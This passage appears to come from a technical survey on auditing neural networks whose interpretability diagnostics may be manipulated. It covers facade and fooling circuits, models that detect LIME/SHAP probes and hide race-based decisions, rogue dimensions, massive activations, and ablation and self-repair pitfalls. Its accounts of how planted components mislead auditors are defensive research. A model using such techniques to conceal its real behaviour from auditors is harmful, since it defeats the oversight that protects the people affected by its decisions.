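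Wang and colleagues say the method resists distortion because of implementation invariance, the property that two networks with equal outputs on every input receive equal scores. This cannot be the whole explanation, because plain gradients have the same property, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. Completeness is a more likely reason, because it requires the facade's scores to add up to the small change in the facade's output. This leaves less room for distortion unless positive and negative scores cancel.

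Looking only at the top-ranked word can also miss a change. In the LSTM, the facade reduced how often Integrated Gradients ranked the first word highest, from 6.1% to 3.8%, but the first word's average share of the attribution rose from 5.2% to 18.1%. Comparing the scores of all the words would reveal this increase.

### When unaltered models give conflicting scores

Measurements often disagree even when nobody has tampered with the model. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, summarize the result as a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In 86% of responses to a separate online survey, people either relied on arbitrary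 rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, give an example from a network that predicts diabetes. For one patient whom the network classified as diabetic, the plain gradient ranked a measure of family history first, while SHAP ranked glucose first. SHAP also treated body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and Integrated Gradients treated it as evidence for diabetes.

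Saturation causes some of these conflicts by making the gradient too small for an important input. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, although x accounts for the whole output, and Integrated Gradients correctly gives x a score of 1. A facade has the opposite effect, making the gradient too large for an unimportant input.

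The direction of the error is therefore a useful but not decisive clue. Sarpong and Commey describe a second problem, shattering, in which a deep network's gradients vary almost like random noise from one input to the next. It can also produce a large gradient where a finite change has little effect. SmoothGrad's averaging should reduce this error, whereas it did little against the facade. An auditor should be most suspicious when the same kind of token scores highly under both Gradient and SmoothGrad on nearly every input, yet replacing it hardly changes the output. Wang and colleagues left defences to later work and did not measure how often such a rule would be wrong.

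The settings also matter. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which two baselines for Integrated Gradients gave most features opposite signs. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in occlusion, where the scores shift with the choice of what to hide and what to put in its place. Before reporting a disagreement, Sarpong and Commey recommend four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as words or pixels.
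2. Compare the baselines and the ways the methods represent a missing feature.
3. Estimate each method's numerical error by running it again with more steps or samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained it.

The second step, applied strictly, would rule out comparing a gradient with Integrated Gradients, because they measure different things. An auditor can still learn from the comparison by checking whether the gap between them is larger than in similar models. In the sentiment model, for example, the gap grew from 6 points to 97. The auditor therefore needs a reference model, ideally a trusted earlier copy of the same network.

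A replacement model of a different type would be less useful. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that even models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type but much less between models of different types, such as a decision-tree model and a linear one.

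*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring the internal components of four ordinary language models by their importance to an answer. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and replacing one component at a time all performed significantly worse than a method trained to find components that together preserve the answer. A misleading gradient score in a language model may therefore be an ordinary error of the scoring method rather than a sign of a part that distorts measurements.

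### A check for feature visualizations

Geirhos and colleagues developed a comparable test for feature visualization. Their fooling circuit sent photographs and artificial images through different units, so they tested whether this also happens in a normal network. If a visualization of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats.

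The test uses units in the last layer, because each of them stands for a known class. For every earlier layer, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the activations that different images produced. They then placed the result on a scale:

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

V is the average correlation between a class's visualization and photographs of that class. S is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and D is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. For example, if S is 0.5, D is 0.2 and V is 0.23, the score is 0.1. A score of 1 means that the network processes the visualization like another photograph of the same class, and a score of 0 means that it processes the visualization like a photograph of a different class.

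In an unmanipulated Inception-V1, the score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many middle layers, photographs of flowers or pizza were at least as similar to photographs of cats as a visualization of a cat was. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

An auditor therefore cannot treat a low score as a sign of tampering, because an unaltered network also scores low. A score far below a reference model's would be more informative, though Geirhos and colleagues designed the check to test visualization methods and did not measure how well it detects altered networks. They also describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for trust. Even a convincing visualization shows only what activates a unit most. They prove that, without strong assumptions about the network, this information cannot guarantee a reliable prediction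 of whether the unit's response to a new image will be closer to its maximum or its minimum.

### When the methods agree but are wrong

Black-box methods do not use gradients, so Wang and colleagues expected a facade to have no effect on them, though they did not test this. But a developer can still mislead LIME and SHAP, because both query the model with artificial inputs that often look different from real data. Chauhan and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, to repeat a published attack that exploits this difference. Like a fooling circuit, the altered model contained a switch. It used race to make decisions about real people, but changed to a harmless rule when a built-in detector flagged an input as artificial.

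Of the two explanation methods, SHAP became gradually less reliable once the detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) passed about 0.5. LIME stayed reliable up to about 0.75 and then failed abruptly. Chauhan and colleagues multiplied the two sets of scores together, and the combination also stayed reliable up to about 0.75 but then declined more gradually than LIME. They had no detector built specifically for the combination, so the result may overstate its resistance.

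Using only real data removes the difference that such a detector relies on. AXE, a test developed by Rawal and colleagues, predicts the model's output from only the features an explanation ranks highest, using the most similar real examples. A good explanation should make this prediction accurate. In all ten altered models they tested, which used race or gender to make decisions about credit or crime, the true explanation scored higher than the false ones. For one credit model, the true explanation scored 1.00 and the false ones 0.68. Two older tests, which change the inputs and measure the effect on the output, failed in three and seven of the ten cases.

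These results come from tables of data in which a single attribute determined the decision, and the researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves. Text would be harder, because a prediction may depend on many words. AXE could also give a high score to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature is closely correlated with one it does use.

Training can also make explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of agreement as something a developer can adjust while training a model. The aim was to make explanations less confusing, but because agreement can be trained, it is weak evidence that the explanations are correct. Wang and colleagues recommend using methods that are as varied as possible, and leave open whether one model could produce misleading results with all of them.

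Comparing attributions cannot detect dummy neurons at all, because they leave every one of these input scores unchanged.

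## Ranking parts by output effect and by share of the measurement

When two measurements disagree, an auditor still has to find the part responsible. Screening narrows the search. The auditor computes each part's output effect and diagnostic share, then plots one against the other. Parts with a large share and a small effect, such as Wang and colleagues' facade, deserve a closer look.

The diagnostic can also be a statistic computed from activations, so screening can detect parts that never affect input scores, such as groups of dummy neurons that cancel each other out.

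### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, made this comparison on four language models of the time: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In each layer, these models represent a token as a list of 768 numbers, or dimensions. The diagnostic was cosine similarity, which researchers use to judge whether a model treats two words as alike. It equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The contribution of dimension i to the similarity of tokens u and v is

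CC_i(u, v) = u_i · v_i / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The contributions of all the dimensions add up to the cosine similarity. A dimension's diagnostic share is therefore its average contribution divided by the average similarity.

For example, the lists (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 100/101, or 0.99, and all of it comes from the first dimension. Without that dimension, the similarity is 0.

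Timkey and van Schijndel averaged similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two of XLNet's layers, a single dimension contributed over 99% of that average. In layer 11 of BERT, one dimension contributed 88%. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed list of numbers, the largest shares were only 3.1% and 10.5%.

A measure can still be useful when one dimension contributes a large average share of it. If that dimension has the same large value for every token, it raises all the similarities by about the same amount and may leave their order intact. To check this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top dimension, recalculated the similarities and reported r², the fraction of the variation in the original similarities that the new ones explain. It was 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT and 0.028 in the last layer of XLNet, so the original similarities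 had depended almost entirely on one dimension. In the last layer of GPT-2, r² was still 0.819 after they removed one dimension but fell to 0.232 after they removed three, so an auditor who removed only one would have missed most of the distortion.

For the output effect, they set one dimension to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

I(i) = (1/n) Σ_s D_KL[ P(s) ‖ P(s | dimension i = 0) ]

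Here P(s) is the model's probability distribution over tokens for input s, D_KL is the KL divergence, and n is 10,000. The calculation was repeated for every dimension in the last four layers of each model. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

"All Bark and No Bite" uses the term "rogue" for dimensions that dominate a similarity measurement. Many of them affected the output more than a typical dimension did, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest. An auditor should therefore compare each dimension's effect with its share, rather than look only for effects close to zero. One way is to scale the effects so that they add up to 1, as the shares do, and divide each share by the scaled effect. In a model with 768 dimensions, a dimension with 99% of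 the similarity and an average effect (1/768, or 0.13%) would have a ratio of about 760.

### Why standardizing the activations repairs the measure

Cosine similarity goes wrong here because some dimensions have averages far from zero and vary over a much wider range than the rest. Standardizing corrects both problems:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where μ_i is the average of dimension i over many tokens and σ_i is its standard deviation, a measure of spread.

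For two unrelated tokens, the product u_i · v_i averages μ_i². One dimension in the last layer of XLNet has a mean of 180, so its average product is 32,400, while the other dimensions have a mean of −0.084 and an average product of 0.007. Subtracting the mean from each dimension brings these average products to zero. A dimension with ten times the spread of another still produces products that vary a hundred times as much, and dividing by σ_i removes this difference. Subtracting the mean was not enough on its own in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also varied widely.

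Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardization against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. It improved the match in nearly every layer, except for the early layers of BERT. After standardization, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, so they do retain the information about word meaning that earlier researchers had concluded was lost.

Standardizing the dimensions changes the measure without changing the model, but it gives every dimension equal weight, whether or not the network uses it. If a developer doubled a layer's width by adding inert dimensions, those dimensions would still account for about half of the standardized measure.

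### Choosing the parts, inputs and tolerance

A screen's result depends on how the auditor divides the network. The facade occupies 256 of the merged model's 1,024 channels and has roughly two-thirds of the sentiment model's attribution. If that share were spread evenly over the facade's channels, each would have 0.26%, less than three times the average of 0.10%. An auditor who screened single channels might overlook the facade, although it would stand out if screened as a whole. The screen is therefore worth repeating with units, heads, layers and groups of parts that are active together. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) measures how skipping each layer changes the output distributions of the Qwen-2.5 language models.

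A small effect can also come from redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing because the other still carries the input. Removing both fixes the output at 0, so the output depends entirely on the pair even though each unit appears inert when tested alone.

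The ranking can also depend on the test inputs. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* ranked attention heads by how much attention they gave to the first token, a common sign of an inactive head. In one OLMo-2 model, this method picked over 60% of the heads in layer 23 when the inputs were questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. With PIQA, the physical reasoning test, it picked mostly heads in early layers, including over half of those in layer 3. Ranking heads by the size of their output relative to other heads in the same layer gave stable results across three datasets.

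An average over inputs can also hide a rare effect. If removing a part causes a KL divergence of 5 on one input in 10,000 and no change on the rest, the average is only 0.0005. An auditor should look at the largest effects as well as the average.

KL divergence is a better measure of output effect than accuracy, which can hide severe damage. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set two weights in the language model OLMo-7B to zero. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.59 to 42,024. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The model could no longer predict text, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

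No standard tolerance separates small effects from large ones. A reasonable starting point is the change in outputs from running the same model at lower numerical precision, since users often accept that change. The auditor should fix the tolerance before seeing the results, to avoid adjusting it until a suspicious part appears or disappears.

### How often ordinary networks contain inert parts

Most parts with a small effect on the output are harmless, because ordinary training produces many of them. In 2023, Voita and colleagues found that silent neurons in the OPT models were concentrated in the early layers. They suggest that these layers handle a limited number of simple patterns and have more neurons than this requires.

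*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* covers 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. On average, zeroing about 12% of a model's attention heads kept its MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The share ranged from about 6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 21% in a version of OLMo-2, and was 17% in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 175 of its 1,024 heads. The researchers chose the heads separately for each input, so the results don't identify a fixed set of heads that a developer could delete permanently.

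Some of these heads would also mislead an auditor who relied on maps of attention weights. A head's output is an attention-weighted average of the values it reads from other tokens, so if those values are close to zero, the output is too, even when the attention pattern looks striking.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and coding accuracy fell by no more than 2%. The removed experts therefore add little to that task, though they may matter for others.

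Some whole layers can also be skipped with little effect, but which ones depends on the model. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a single test of one 36-layer model, in which skipping layers was harmful up to about layer 25 and made little difference after that. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), the layers that could be skipped were mostly in the first 40% to 60% of the network. One of its models, LLaDA, writes by filling in masked text rather than adding one token at a time. Skipping eight chosen layers preserved 94% of LLaDA's score on school mathematics problems, but only 40% when the skipped layers were allowed to be consecutive.

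These figures count all parts with a small effect on the output, whatever their share of the measurement. Also requiring a large share shortens the list, but ordinary models still have parts that qualify. Timkey and van Schijndel found rogue dimensions in all four models they tested.

### Large values that a model needs

A part's size is not evidence that it is surplus. Many language models have massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest. The usual definition requires a value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. These values dominate any average or vector length that includes them.

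*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how huge values appear and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is half a layer) add these values to a few channels, usually for only a handful of tokens. Later blocks pass them along almost unchanged, and blocks near the end cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 blocks, the values appear at block 14 and disappear at blocks 70 and 72.

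Although the final blocks cancel them, massive activations can still affect the output. Each block begins by rescaling a token's activations to a fixed length. One huge value therefore shrinks all the others, so the block receives almost the same input for that token whatever the text. The model can then use that input as a constant, for example to steer attention.

Models differ widely in how much they depend on these values. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set the values to zero where they first appeared. LLaMA-2-7B stopped working, while OPT-6.7B was unaffected. The researchers found no clear predictor of the result. Replacing the values with their average left perplexity almost unchanged even in LLaMA-2-7B, which suggests that the model needs the values to be present but not to vary.

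It is less clear whether language models need massive activations at all. Sun and colleagues conclude that these activations work as constants of this kind, but also found that changing the network's design could suppress them without harming language modelling. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The massive activations reappeared inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they serve a function. Both results can be true, since a trained network may depend on something that a differently designed network would not need. An auditor needs to consider only the effect in the model being examined.

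Single weights also vary in how much they affect the output. Subramanian and colleagues tested weights that earlier researchers had located by looking for sudden spikes in activations. Zeroing between one and six of them ruined all five models tested. In Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy from 80.3% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights in the same kind of layer changed almost nothing. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, where zeroing two weights had ruined the model. The researchers used different search methods for the two groups, so the unaffected models may still have vital weights elsewhere.

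In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a few experts produce the massive activations in such models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of these "super experts" among its 6,144 experts, and removing them cut its score on school mathematics problems from 89.6% to 42.4%. The table compares perplexity on Wikipedia text before and after several of these removals.

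| What the researchers removed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activations | OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Massive activations | Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Massive activations | Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Massive activations | LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 |
| Two largest weights | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Two weights linked to activation spikes | OLMo-1B | 13.09 | 47,951 |
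| Randomly chosen experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.70 | 8.71 |
| Three super experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.70 | 59.86 |

Perplexity can also understate the damage from removing a part. When Su and colleagues removed ten of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 79% to zero. Small errors in predicting each token probably accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. An auditor should therefore check that removing a part has little effect on complete answers as well as on single predictions.

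How often a model uses a part is no more reliable than the part's size as a guide to its importance. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning the least-used experts removed some super experts. Su and colleagues also found experts in the final layers that produce extreme outputs but matter much less than super experts. These final-layer experts are the kind of part a screen would flag.

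### Comparing with clean models

The screen also flags parts of ordinary models, so an auditor needs to know how extreme a part is for its kind of network. The most direct way to find out is to run the same screen on trusted models with the same design and look for parts of the audited model that are more extreme than any in the trusted ones.

As with attributions, the best reference is an earlier version of the same model. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) barely changed the distribution of head scores. Su and colleagues found the same super experts before and after fine-tuning in all three models they compared. Fine-tuning alone would therefore hardly explain a new part with a large share of the measurement and a small effect on the output. A model of a different size from the same family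 is a less reliable reference, because the head scores of Qwen2.5-14B differed from those of the smaller Qwen2.5 models on most measures.

One reference may not be enough, because large values can vary between training runs. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* includes Qwen models with a trained prefix, a set of learned values placed before the prompt. The largest outputs of all three super experts were below 1 in one run but ranged from 185 to 756 in two other runs of the same recipe.

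### Comparing with randomized networks

An auditor without a clean model can still make a randomized copy by keeping the network's design and replacing its weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a formal test based on such copies. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested.

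The auditor chooses a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the real model and for B randomized copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as large as in the real model) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that a random network would rarely give such a high result. With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100.

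In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT, so their accuracy was not evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomized copies. In a third experiment, they predicted the location of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and still explained about 38% after passing through randomized layers. Much of a probe's score can therefore come from information already in the input.

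Randomizing every weight tests whether a result depends on training, while randomizing only the later layers, as in the Pythia experiment, tests what those layers add to the embeddings. Neither test can show that someone planted a part, because rogue dimensions and massive activations develop during training, and an ordinary trained model would probably look abnormal beside random ones. Randomized copies are most useful for checking whether a diagnostic is informative. Clean trained models are a better comparison for judging whether a part is unusual.

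### Correcting for thousands of tests

A screen tests many parts at once, so some will look unusual by chance. A model with 12 layers of 768 dimensions has 9,216 dimensions to test. The usual 5% threshold would flag about 460 of them even if all were ordinary.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0000054. To reach a p-value that small with the formula above, an auditor would need more than 184,000 comparison networks. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged parts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05·k/9,216, and flags the first k parts. But with 100 comparison networks, no p-value can be below 0.0099, so the method can flag either at least 1,825 dimensions or none, and it would miss a few planted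 parts on their own.

A more practical method is to compute one number for each network, such as the highest ratio of share to effect among its parts, and compare the audited model's number with that of each comparison network. This is a single test, so 20 comparison networks are enough for the 5% threshold. It is easy to produce 20 randomized copies, but not 20 trained models of the same design. With only four clean models, the p-value cannot fall below 0.2, however extreme the suspect part is.

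## Removing units, heads and layers

A screen gives the auditor a list of suspect parts, which the auditor then tests by ablation. To show that a part distorts a measurement, the auditor has to compare the measurement, as well as the outputs, before and after removing the part.

### What the ablation should change

Replacing an inert part that distorts a diagnostic should change the diagnostic but leave the outputs the same, within a tolerance fixed in advance. Removing Wang and colleagues' facade from the sentiment model would do both, changing about 1% of the predictions and reducing the share of reviews in which the first word ranks highest from 99.5% to 8.3%.

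An auditor needs to check both the outputs and the diagnostic. Checking only the outputs would flag every silent neuron in the OPT models, because removing one doesn't change the predictions, even though it doesn't change the input scores either. If the auditor checked only the diagnostic, they would flag parts that the outputs depend on. For example, in f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 0.01·sin(1000·x2), deleting the first term raises x2's share of the gradient at x2 = 0 from 77% to 100%, but it also removes nearly all of the output.

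| Outputs | Diagnostic | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Changes | The part distorts the diagnostic, or another part has taken over its work |
| Same | Same | The part is harmless surplus, or another part has taken over its work |
| Change | Changes | The part does real work, or belongs to a group that cancels out |
| Change | Same | The part does real work that the diagnostic misses |

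A large share of the diagnostic is not enough reason to suspect a part of distorting it. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) traced how much each part of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, contributed to its answers. Parts in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, with or without the task under study, much as a constant bias would. Parts that earlier experiments had linked to the task lost credit when the task was absent.

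### Choosing a replacement value

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary to the model. Suppose a neuron u equals 10 on every input, and the next unit computes ReLU(2·u + v − 20), where v lies between 0 and 5. The next unit normally outputs v. Setting u to zero makes it output zero for every v, so u appears vital even though it carries no information.

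Large models have the same problem because every head and layer adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant part can push later layers outside their normal range. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more parts to perform well when the researchers zeroed the rest than when they replaced the rest with averages.

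Replacing a neuron's value with its average can also be misleading. Suppose a neuron is −1 or 1 equally often, and the next layer uses only its absolute value. The sign has no effect on the output, but the average is 0, a value the neuron never takes, and using it changes the next layer's result from 1 to 0. Resampling avoids this by using the neuron's value on another, randomly chosen input, but that value may be inconsistent with what the rest of the network has computed from the current input.

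Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two causes of damage. Deletion removes information that later parts need, while "spoofing" inserts misleading information. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argmin_a E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, L measures the difference, and E averages over the test inputs. The search starts from the part's average value and improves it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a smaller average difference than the best constant, because choosing at random only averages the results of different constants.

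Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". The last column below gives the effect of optimal ablation as a share of each method's effect, for the median head or layer. Counterfactual ablation uses the value from a matched sentence with different names.

| Replacement | What it assumes | Optimal effect as a share |
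|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is neutral | 11.1% |
| Mean | The network handles the average normally | 33.0% |
| Resampled | A value from another input fits the current one | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | A suitable matched input exists | 88.9% |
| Optimized | One constant can serve for all the test inputs | 100% |

For the median part, nearly nine-tenths of the effect of zeroing therefore came from the choice of zero. An auditor who used zero could wrongly clear an inert part because removing it seemed to do damage. The optimized constant is a fairer test of inertness, though the auditor should choose it on one set of inputs and measure the effect on another. (Some tests do the opposite and look for the most damaging replacement.)

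Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far replacing a neuron's value shifts its signal. Suppose a neuron is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. On their scale, a statement's normal value has a dose of +1, the midpoint of 2 has a dose of 0, and the other statement's value has a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, a shift 1.5 times as large as a full reversal. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which makes the signal stronger than normal. Zeroing this neuron therefore makes both statements look more false instead of removing the neuron's information.

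A result obtained with one replacement value may not hold for another. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) reduced four small image classifiers to the parts needed for their outputs on given images. They then let the removed parts take any values that nearby images could produce. The outputs stayed within tolerance for only 38% to 58% of the reduced networks found by replacing the removed parts with zeros, and for 33% to 63% of those found by using averages. A search that used formal verification at every step reached 100%, but it took 3 to 90 minutes on average, while the other searches took under a second.

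The replacement also affects the diagnostic half of the test. Replacing a part with any fixed value removes its contribution to the input gradient, because a constant has no slope. But the XLNet dimension that averages 180 would dominate cosine similarity just as much if the auditor replaced it with 180, so the auditor has to leave it out of the calculation.

### Pairs that mislead single removals

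Suppose two neurons both have activation 2, and their outgoing weights to the next unit are +5 and −5, so their contributions of 10 and −10 cancel. Removing the first lowers the next unit's input by 10, and removing the second raises it by 10, so each neuron looks essential. Removing both leaves that input unchanged. If the two activations are always equal, the pair is inert on every network input, like the cancelling groups of dummy neurons.

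A better replacement value does not solve this. If both activations vary between 1 and 3, replacing one with the average of 2 still shifts the next unit by up to 5. The direction of the shifts is more informative than KL divergence. Removing each unit separately gives shifts of −10 and +10, which add up to zero, whereas KL divergence is never negative, so both removals would look harmful. An auditor who suspects a cancelling group should therefore record signed changes at the next layer's input.

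Backup units cause the opposite error. When either of two units is enough to produce the output, as in the example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, removing only one leaves the output unchanged. Each therefore looks inert, even though the network needs at least one of them.

### Self-repair

Ordinary language models contain backups of this kind. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer could cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious source of redundancy. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect and left a small but noticeable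 change in the output.

The clearest example comes from the Mary and John task, where three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, and eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as one would expect from the individual removals.

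Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Their method therefore measures each candidate u twice, once with the known main parts S in place and once without them:

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z − z_u)

Here z is the model's list of logits, the subscript shows which parts were removed, and E measures the size of a change. A backup has a large growth score, while a part irrelevant in both conditions scores zero. With 141 candidate heads, the method needs 284 measurements instead of having to search every combination.

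The growth score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage but lowered the figure to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were removed. Part of the change after an ablation comes from layer normalization, which rescales the remaining activations. Holding the scaling at its original values raised the figure from 94% to 98%. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across 12 tests, the average rank correlation between the growth score and a separate measure of repair was only 0.12.

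An auditor can apply the same idea to a part that looks inert by removing it and then measuring the effect of also removing each of the others in turn. If another part now matters much more, the two share work, and the part that looked inert may not be surplus. The test works whichever of the two is the backup, because removing either one changes the other's effect by the same signed amount. It fails if three parts can each do the job alone, because the third still does it when the other two are removed.

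Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups become active in response to damage. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength of those neurons' signal by measured amounts. Of 81 later units, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the change in signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Such a "counterweight" already reduces support for the answer in the intact model. Weakening the main signal makes this reduction smaller, which looks like a repair.

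This account fits heads that harm the answer until the main parts are removed, but it is based on one kind of question at one answer position. It also gives auditors more reason to check whether removing a part improves or worsens the answer. Removing one of these heads from an intact model improves the answer, so an auditor who looked only for lost accuracy could mistake the head for an inert part.

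### Interaction terms

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general explanation for these misleading results. They use a normal input and an altered one, such as the same sentence with new names. Let Y(1, 1) be the output score when the part and the rest of the network both process the normal input. A 0 in the first place gives the part its value from the altered input, and a 0 in the second place does the same for the rest. Then

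effect of removing the part = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)  
effect of restoring the part = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)  
interaction = effect of removing − effect of restoring

If two units back each other up, removing one has an effect of 0 and restoring one has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. If the network needs both units, removing one has an effect of 1 and restoring one has an effect of 0, so the interaction is +1. Most studies report only the effect of removal and treat it as a property of the part alone, although it also depends on the state of everything else.

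The size of the interaction depends on how different the two inputs are and how strongly the later layers depart from simple addition. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of heads by removal and by restoration had a correlation of 0.996 when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation fell to 0.509 on the Mary and John task with new names. In larger versions of GPT-2, it fell as low as 0.15 on that task and 0.10 on a task about comparing years. Interactions were practically zero in 99 of 129 networks that a compiler built from short programs. Researchers use these networks to benchmark methods for finding important parts, so good scores on them may not carry over to trained models.

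Interactions explain why researchers tend to miss backup heads. The most important name mover had a restoration effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which left a removal effect of only 0.294. Four backup heads ranked 4th to 12th by restoration but 15th to 128th by removal. Ranking by restoration alone, however, would miss heads that work only when others are active. Most of the heads that detect a repeated name or pass that information on ranked in the top 26 by removal but fell outside it by restoration.

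Removing more parts of a network can do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered the score by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the 26 were present but pushed it toward the wrong name once the 26 were removed.

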